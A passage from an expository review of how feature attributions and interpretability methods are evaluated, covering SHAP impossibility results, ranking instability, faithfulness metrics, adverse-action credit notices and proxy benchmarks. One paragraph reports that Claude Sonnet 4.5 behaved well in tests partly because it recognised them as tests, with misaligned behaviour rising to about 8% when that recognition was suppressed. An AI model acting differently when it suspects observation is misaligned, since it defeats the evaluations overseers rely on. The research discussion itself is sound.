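A coin toss already reaches this limit, with ½ for each. A ranking contains less information than the scores that produced it, so the limit applies to rankings too.

One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case. Training doesn't select for models on which SHAP fails, and real networks might be regular enough for the scores to be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem can't exclude this, but they offer two kinds of evidence against it. First, they show that for curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time for a range of baselines. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and asked whether raising a feature would increase the output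 more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 altered copies of each input.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels, so the image results are weak evidence about whether an attribution map can identify an important region.

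Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to a study by Liu and colleagues of eligibility rules for cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply if each rule is either in force or not, because it covers only continuous features and discrete ones with more than a few values. But the inference is still unsafe. If dropping one rule raises the ratio by 0.1 while a second rule is in force and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise, the two effects average to a Shapley value of zero.

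### Running the model instead

To answer questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs. In their example, a watermark might occupy ten pixels, and the question is whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never report a false one. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, so that an effect cannot occur only between the values tried. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the brute-force version is impractical for whole images.

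Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a simpler method, the plain gradient, can always distinguish a model that responds to a sufficiently small change in one feature from a model that doesn't. Complete and linear methods can still fail at this. They are sensitive to the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained.

This theorem is therefore poor support for the idea that importance has no true answer. Models A and B each respond to income in a definite way, and grading the methods in the experiments required such facts. A score of 5 is also correct for both models as an account of how far income moved the output from the baseline, but it shouldn't be used to predict what a small change would do. The theorem does weaken the argument, common among defenders of Integrated Gradients, that a method that satisfies good axioms should score best on a good test,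 because completeness is one of those axioms and is part of the reason the method fails here.

### One ranking for many retrained models

A different argument starts from what happens when somebody trains the same kind of model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can meet three requirements at once. (They also describe the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.)

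Here, a ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution score for $j$ is higher. A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. SHAP's completeness is a different property, which concerns what the attribution scores sum to.

The proof is short. Suppose that training can produce two models, the first scoring $j$ above $k$ and the second scoring $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues verified the argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

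For example, when the coin flip is recorded twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, a ranking that puts $x_1$ first is correct for the model $f(x) = x_1$ but wrong for $f(x) = x_2$.

The argument depends on the premise that some models rank the features in opposite orders, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They derive it from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model gives another model that predicts equally well and has the two scores reversed. Correlation without this symmetry is not enough. In data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit history, yet no pair of correlated features had an unstable ranking, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history length. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's subtitle, according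 to which no such ranking exists "under collinearity".

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to estimate how common the problem is. On each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets, or 68%, at least one such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models.

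This doesn't support the paper's opening statement that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, because a single swap near the bottom of the ranking is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could swap. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But the survey can also overcount unstable pairs. By their own calculation, a pair whose true rate of reversal is 5% will exceed the threshold by luck in 7.5% of surveys, and a dataset with dozens of such pairs has dozens of chances for this to happen. The survey still shows that some instability is common in tables with many columns.

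The effect can be large for individual pairs of features. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, two measurements of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order reversed at a rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the instability arose because the experiment changed the test examples along with the model. With the test examples held fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

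Small neural networks were even less stable, with 380 of 435 pairs unstable. Because SHAP scores for neural networks are estimates, Caraker and colleagues also recomputed the scores of one fixed network 20 times. Only 47 pairs were unstable across these runs, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks rather than errors in the scores.

### Averaging and reporting ties

The proposed remedy gives up completeness. The analyst trains $M$ models, averages each feature's SHAP score over all of them, and declares a tie between two features whose average scores are too close. The test for closeness is

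$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two scores. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. On artificial data with groups of correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within a group from between 16 and 19% to between 3 and 4%.

Averaging reduced the reversal rate for the two breast cancer measurements slowly, from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, and by their own formula it would take about 120 to bring this pair's rate down to 5%. A tie can also be hard to interpret because $Z$ grows with the number of models. Even a tiny average difference will eventually pass the threshold, so a tie may mean only that the analyst trained too few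 models.

The averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but it can describe an individual model poorly. In the coin example, if half of the models use $x_1$ and half use $x_2$, the two features tie in the average, even though the model $f(x) = x_1$ depends only on $x_1$.

The theorem's conflict arises only when one ranking has to serve every model that training might have produced. For any one model, the ranking that follows its own scores is faithful and complete by definition, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives the same ranking every time. That is enough for a bank that must explain what its own model did, but a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model needs a ranking that holds across models, because a finding that depends on a random seed has little value. The theorem also assumes that $\phi_j(f)$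 is the right measure of importance in $f$, which is the point in dispute when researchers test attribution methods.

### Tests that disagree about one model

Even for a single fixed model, accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some pair of explanations of the same output, the first is better by one criterion and the second is better by the other. They show that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent. These three measures of faithfulness compare a model's outputs before and after a change to its input.

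Their example is a model with four features that gives its answer a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. There are three competing explanations, P, Q and R. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only the top two features of each explanation count.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
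|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one metric. P gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features, 1 and 2, leaves a score of 1. Q is best on sufficiency because keeping only its top two, features 2 and 3, leaves a score of 7. R is best on comprehensiveness because removing its top two, features 3 and 4, lowers the score by 19. Those two features matter least when removed one at a time, but removing both leaves only features 1 and 2.

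The three results would disagree however much data we had, and none of them comes from an error. Shanklin and colleagues invented the model to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues locate the disagreement by writing each criterion in a common form. For an explanation $e$ of an input $x$, and a model whose score for its answer is $s$,

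$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

The formula has three components. The comparisons, drawn from the distribution $\nu$, are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment $\ell$ defines a good response to each one, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Infidelity uses random changes to the input, counts a response as good if the output changes by the amount predicted from the attribution scores, and averages the assessments. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the selected features, and counts a large fall in the output as good.

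Changing one component can change the verdict. P does better on infidelity because the example removes one feature at a time. If features 3 and 4 were removed together, the fall predicted from P would be 3, but the real fall would be 19.

The paper rewrites eight criteria in this form. It leaves out remove-and-retrain tests because they change the model as well as the input. Those tests also require choosing which new models to train and how.

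Shanklin and colleagues think the tests they examine disagree mainly because attribution scores don't specify what they claim about the model. In their view, researchers agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but its accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim. A list of selected features might mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that these features would be enough to produce it. In the four-feature example, different lists best satisfy these two claims. Researchers might also hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments that make different errors, but Shanklin and colleagues don't think either is the main explanation.

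Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar argument in 2021. As Shanklin and colleagues recount it, they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people take it to describe. If readers assume that the highlighted words in a review led to the model's prediction, then the test should check that claim, even if the method's designer intended something else.

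The claim that researchers share one requirement is weaker than the claim that tests conflict. To fit the common form, a criterion has to judge explanations by the model's outputs alone. The framework therefore excludes tests based on a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation must describe the computation inside the network. Shanklin and colleagues find agreement among the eight criteria partly because of how they chose them.

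### Reasons for refusing credit

The dispute has practical importance in US law, because a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons", and the official guidance does not prescribe one method for choosing them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. A Shapley calculation then divides the difference between the two risk scores among the factors, and the lender lists those with the largest shares in its notice to the applicant.

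The reference profile is one open choice. Nair and colleagues use a strong applicant in their illustration, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the application failed, not why it was less than excellent. One example in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The choice is therefore considerably narrower in this setting.

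Joint effects are harder to treat. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
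| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, yet correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it. But the second column counts the same 4 points twice, so its entries add up to 13.5 instead of the actual difference of 9.5.

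The second column doesn't always give better advice either. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, improving one alone would achieve nothing, so both would score zero, although their Shapley shares would still be 2 each. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law support both approaches and don't supply a rule for joint effects.

The law is clearer about which model the notice must describe. According to the official guidance, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over retrained models for such notices. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model, and averaging gave all of them a stable one. However,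 if a lender uses only one of those models, the other 24 never scored the application. If the lender's model used salary but not bonuses, a notice that listed both would be false, even if averaging made it stable.

### Once somebody fixes the question

Questions about importance still have correct answers once we specify what we are measuring. In the credit example, the model has a definite output for each of the 16 combinations of improved and unimproved factors, and both columns of the table follow from those outputs by arithmetic. Credit history and use of credit tie as the single improvement that would lower this applicant's risk most, while late payments get the largest share when we divide the whole difference by Shapley's rule. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that whether an explanation is faithful is determinate once somebody fixes the comparisons, the assessment and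 the aggregation.

The same reply applies to the other two arguments. There is a definite answer to whether a small rise in income raises model B's output, and to which copy of the coin flip the function $f(x) = x_1$ uses. The critics have refuted only the idea of a ranking that is correct for every purpose, which a tester doesn't need.

A problem with this reply is that somebody has to choose the question. If a lender can choose the reference profile and how to treat joint effects after seeing the results, it can also pick the reasons that are hardest for the applicant to contest. The choice constrains the lender only if it is made before the lender sees the results and others can inspect it.

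The same condition applies to retraining tests. ROAR's result about what new models can learn is as definite as any answer in the credit table, but it counts mainly against a ranking that was meant to show what they can learn.

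## The case for judging explanations by their use, and the dispute over proxies

A natural starting point for choosing what an explanation should be accurate about is the job people need it for. A fraud analyst has to decide whether to block a payment, and an engineer has to find out why a classifier fails on photographs taken at night. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps them do that. Automatic scores, whether from deleting features or from retraining, then matter only as far as they predict such help, and only experiments with users can show whether they do.

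### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave this view its standard form. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a model. For example, nobody can list in advance every way a credit model might discriminate, so somebody has to judge the reasons for its decisions. They distinguish three levels at which researchers can check whether an explanation serves its purpose.

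The most direct kind of evaluation is application-grounded, in which real users do their real work with the explanation. For example, researchers might compare how well doctors make diagnoses with the system's explanations and with explanations from another person. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task, such as forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal score as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

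Deletion tests and retraining tests belong to this last level. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They left open which proxies suit which applications, but suggested finding out by building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method, and patterns in the table would reveal which tasks need similar explanations. The table would be expensive to build because every cell requires a study in a real application.

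Most machine-learning researchers have evaluated explanations without testing them on users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since they checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, yet 76.5% had found the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

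### Do the cheaper levels predict the real one?

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simplified task with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, gave explanations that either showed four other plates it treated as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

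In the simplified task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, participants could see the AI's recommendation and explanation but made the decision themselves. People trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates in the simplified task, but those that listed ingredients in the real one. Buçinca and colleagues had expected such differences because the simplified task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision save effort and may barely look at it.

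In the real task, participants were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, although they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Asking users which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find the one that helps them. The result is only partly evidence against the simplified task, whose participants preferred the similar plates. Their preference did not predict what users in the real task would like, but it happened to match the explanation that helped those users catch mistakes.

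*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested automatic scores directly. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features, using two types of model and five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. For each case they saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short written description. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

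The table gives the results for five of the versions. The deletion and insertion scores measure how the model's uncertainty changes as top-ranked features are removed or restored. The last three columns are odds ratios. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with seeing no explanation, so 1 means no difference, and a confidence value of 1.58 means the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% higher. The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation.

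| How the method fills in missing features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Independently for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| From cases similar to this one | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
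| From altered cases with a different outcome | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

People found the version with the best deletion score and the version with the best insertion score the least clear of the eight. The clearest version tied for the worst insertion score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also looked at individual cases, testing whether each explanation's scores predicted its ratings after controlling for case difficulty and analyst experience. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Sparsity, the concentration of the attribution on a few features, was associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

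Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the metrics are "decoupled" from usefulness, but their evidence for this is indirect. None of the eight versions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, so there was no established benefit for a metric to predict. The metrics failed to predict how people felt about the explanations, but the food experiment had already shown that people can favor the less helpful explanation. The estimates for accuracy are also imprecise. For the clearest version, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a substantial benefit is still possible. In addition, the metrics graded all the features, up to 54, while the analysts saw only four.

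The study undermines using deletion scores to choose explanations for analysts. But a deletion score could still measure faithfulness well, since a correct account of a complicated model may well be confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the metrics for debugging.

### Replacing people with a student model

Testing people takes time and money, so some researchers use a second model instead. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the model under study the teacher and train another model, the student, to imitate it. One version of the student, $S_0$, learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs alone. Another, $S_E$, also receives explanations during training. Neither gets an explanation at test time, when it could simply give away the teacher's answer. Simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree,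 and the value of the explanations is the difference they make to it:

$$A(S, T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big], \qquad \text{benefit} = A(S_E, T) - A(S_0, T).$$

This test stays closer to the original model than ROAR does, because the student has to match the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels. But it still has trouble with redundant features. In the example of the coin flip recorded twice, with $f(x) = x_1$ as the teacher, a student that copies $x_2$ agrees with the teacher on every input where the two records match, so it scores 100% without any explanation. A correct explanation that names $x_1$ and a false one that names $x_2$ therefore both have a benefit of zero. The test can separate them only on altered inputs where the two records differ. On those inputs, a student that follows the correct explanation always matches the teacher,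 and one that follows the false explanation never does.

The score also depends on the student. Suppose the explanations of a sentiment classifier highlight words such as "superb". They might raise a weak student's simulation accuracy from 70% to 80%, but a strong student's only from 95% to 96%, because it has already learned what "superb" means. The strong student's high accuracy comes mostly from its own ability, and even its one-point gain depends on what it learned beforehand. Pruthi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest averaging the benefit over many students and different amounts of training data, though somebody still has to choose which students to include.

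A benefit to a student model also does not guarantee a benefit to people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that Pruthi and colleagues' study with human participants gave significantly different results from their automatic test. The paper proposes designing the simulated user around what a human participant would see. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a student test with a judge-based test of whether explanations help to predict a model's answers to altered questions. For explanations that put attribution scores into sentences with a fixed template, the two tests agreed weakly or ranked the results in opposite directions. Attribution methods that do well on the judge-based test may therefore not help a student.

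### Proxy tasks tied to a final goal

Research on large language models has brought the question of proxies into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now measure progress on practical tasks. They say each project should have a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, and a proxy task on which researchers can already measure progress. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal.

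Their main example of a bad proxy comes from their own work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity from a small number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more by testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, and results like this led the team to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders.

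A better proxy, in their view, came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in these tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The final goal is to evaluate future models reliably, but nobody can test methods on those models yet, so suppressing the same problem in a current model is a reasonable substitute.

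Google DeepMind's approach, like Doshi-Velez and Kim's, judges explanations by their use, but it doesn't require human participants. A score without an obvious use isn't enough. The approach would still allow retraining tests. A researcher looking for a small set of medical measurements from which new models can diagnose a disease could use keep-and-retrain, and success would be direct progress toward that goal. A good retraining score should be much less persuasive if the goal is to discover whether an existing model relies on a hospital's timestamp.

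### The demand to exclude rival explanations

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this approach relies on an assumption it does not test. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the final goal only if the method has found something in the model that also matters outside the proxy task. A different account of the model might explain the same success but imply failure on the final goal. They argue that researchers cannot know which result to expect until the evidence rules out that account.

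*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a translation model. Spanish has grammatical gender, so a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must make the doctor male or female. Suppose that one neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and that in the data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations predict the neuron's activity perfectly on these data. Only new inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can show which is right.

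The two sides draw on similar evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite the failure of classifiers built on sparse autoencoders under distribution shift as a sign that the original data did not determine which features would generalise. Google DeepMind takes the same kind of failure as evidence that proxy tasks are valuable, because testing on unfamiliar data exposed it. Google DeepMind also tells researchers to ask how a proxy could diverge from the goal. For Sonnet 4.5, it acknowledges that it is hard to check whether a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention.

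The remaining disagreement is about how much assurance to require. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the conditions under which the data determine it. That would make failures easier to predict, but they concede that the strongest guarantees, about what a model would have done on a particular input, are "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". It is easier to meet a weaker version of their demand, in which researchers name the most plausible rival explanation and test the model where that explanation predicts a different result. For a good ROAR score, an obvious rival is that the ranking found information that new models can use but the original model ignored, and repeating the retraining would not rule this out.

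### A proxy with checkable answers

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a benchmark that fits much of this advice. They judge an explanation by whether it helps somebody predict how a language model will behave after its prompt is edited. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and got the range of possible outputs wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers' system renamed them `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code unchanged.

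This resembles a deletion test, but the replacement is ordinary text instead of a grey patch or a blank. To produce the cases, an automated system collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour. A second agent then tries around 10 to 15 edits to isolate the cause, measuring each on 30 new responses. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

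Karvonen and colleagues base the answer key on the individual experiments rather than on the explanation, which may be partly wrong. They turn the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because each was a hypothesis the investigating agent had considered worth testing.

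The evaluation of interpretability tools used a language model as a predictor. It read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about this activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features. The table gives the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

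| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement with a second target model, with more or fewer tool consultations, or on a larger set of 4,433 claims without their quality filters.

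The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The passages Opus consulted stated the causal link for only three of 479 sampled true claims.

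In one case, a plausible description misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, it had identified the setting as the only place the name appeared and had leaned towards the correct answer.

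Similar tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and others try to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easy to spot because the tools detect a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In natural cases the cause is already in the prompt, and it is hard to recognise which part matters. This is direct evidence that success on planted features may not carry over to natural ones.

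### Why build a test nobody needs to pass?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit has no practical value, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They defend the benchmark as a proxy. People most need interpretability tools for questions whose answers no other method can check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can measure how reliable the tools are on those questions, for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available substitute is a set of questions of the same kind whose answers researchers can check.

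The benchmark partly meets the demand of Joshi and colleagues. The false claims represent rival explanations, and the comparison with a predictor given only the conversation prevents a tool from getting credit for repeating its contents. But a tool could pass by describing which inputs change the behaviour without being right about the computation in between. This isn't a flaw in the test, because Karvonen and colleagues restrict their claims to behaviour, but it would matter if somebody took a high score as proof that the tool could detect unspoken thoughts.

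The tools' failure is also hard to generalize. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, in which case no tool could help. But at least a little improvement was possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, and both beat Opus on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033. The benchmark excluded tools that intervene on the model, since these could come close to running the experiment. It also didn't include attribution rankings, so its results don't show whether a ranking of the words in a prompt would have helped.

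### Useful explanations that are false

Judging explanations by their use is also risky, because an explanation can influence or even help people without being true of the model. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid its bias as when a truthful one revealed it. In the fraud study, filling in features from similar cases raised the odds of higher confidence by 58% but left accuracy unchanged. Someone measuring usefulness by trust or confidence would have counted both the misleading explanation and the filled-in features as useful.

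Measuring the quality of decisions avoids this mistake but can reward an explanation that is wrong about the model. Suppose a fraud model looks only at the country of a purchase, but an explanation highlights an unusually large amount and a new device. If these are signs of fraud, the explanation could help an analyst catch more of it. An auditor who used the same explanation to check for discrimination by country would miss the problem.

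Testing explanations by whether they help predict the model's behaviour is not a complete safeguard either. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, and gave the explanations to five other models to predict the effects of edits. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They improved the predictions of the weakest models, which had done poorly with the conversation alone, but worsened those of the strongest. The objection to the student test applies here too, because whether the explanations helped depended on which model read them.

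Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to pay much more attention to users, but they still consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, though not sufficient. Whether a test of usefulness also checks faithfulness depends on the task. An analyst can make good decisions about payments with a false explanation of the model if it points to real signs of fraud. But an auditor who must predict what the model will do when only the country changes cannot rely on such an explanation for long.

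## Does equal accuracy after retraining show that the kept features matter?

Equal accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the kept features mattered to the original model, because a new model can match the original's accuracy by using features that the original never read. The example of the coin flip recorded twice proves this.

### The tests on the coin flip

In that example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label, $x_3$ is noise, and the trained model is $f(x) = x_1$. Suppose an explanation names one feature as the important one. The table gives the accuracy each test would measure, with 0 as the fill value for deletion.

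| Feature named | Keep only this feature, retrain | Remove this feature, retrain | Delete this feature from $f$, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $x_2$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $x_3$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Keep-and-retrain gives $x_2$ a perfect score, although $f$ doesn't use it. Remove-and-retrain gives the same result for all three features because at least one copy of the flip always remains. It therefore can't distinguish the feature that $f$ depends on from noise. Only the last column matches how $f$ behaves.

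Retraining can also give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose that training went wrong and produced the model $g(x) = x_3$, which is right half the time. A faithful explanation of $g$ names $x_3$, but a new model trained on $x_3$ alone can only guess, so it scores 50%. An explanation that falsely names $x_1$ scores 100%, and keeping one feature at random would give 83% on average.

The argument also applies to models that do better than guessing, which people are more likely to want explained. If $x_3$ agreed with the label 80% of the time, $g$ would be right 80% of the time and might look good enough to use. Retraining on $x_3$ alone would then give 80% accuracy, compared with an average of 93% for a randomly chosen feature and 100% for the feature named by the false explanation. People often want an explanation so they can find out whether a model relies on a weak clue when a better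 one is available. The faithful explanation would pass if the test compared the new model's accuracy with $g$'s own 80%, but so would a false explanation that named another feature with the same accuracy.

Passing a keep-and-retrain test is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for the model to rely on the kept features. Hooker and colleagues advise masking inputs that the model is known to ignore, which fixes the first example. If the tester blanks out $x_2$ in advance, removing $x_1$ leaves only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. But the tester has to know that $f$ ignores $x_2$. The tester could learn this by scrambling $x_2$ and running $f$ again, and scrambling $x_1$ the same way would show that $f$ depends on it, without any retraining.

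### What the new model's accuracy establishes

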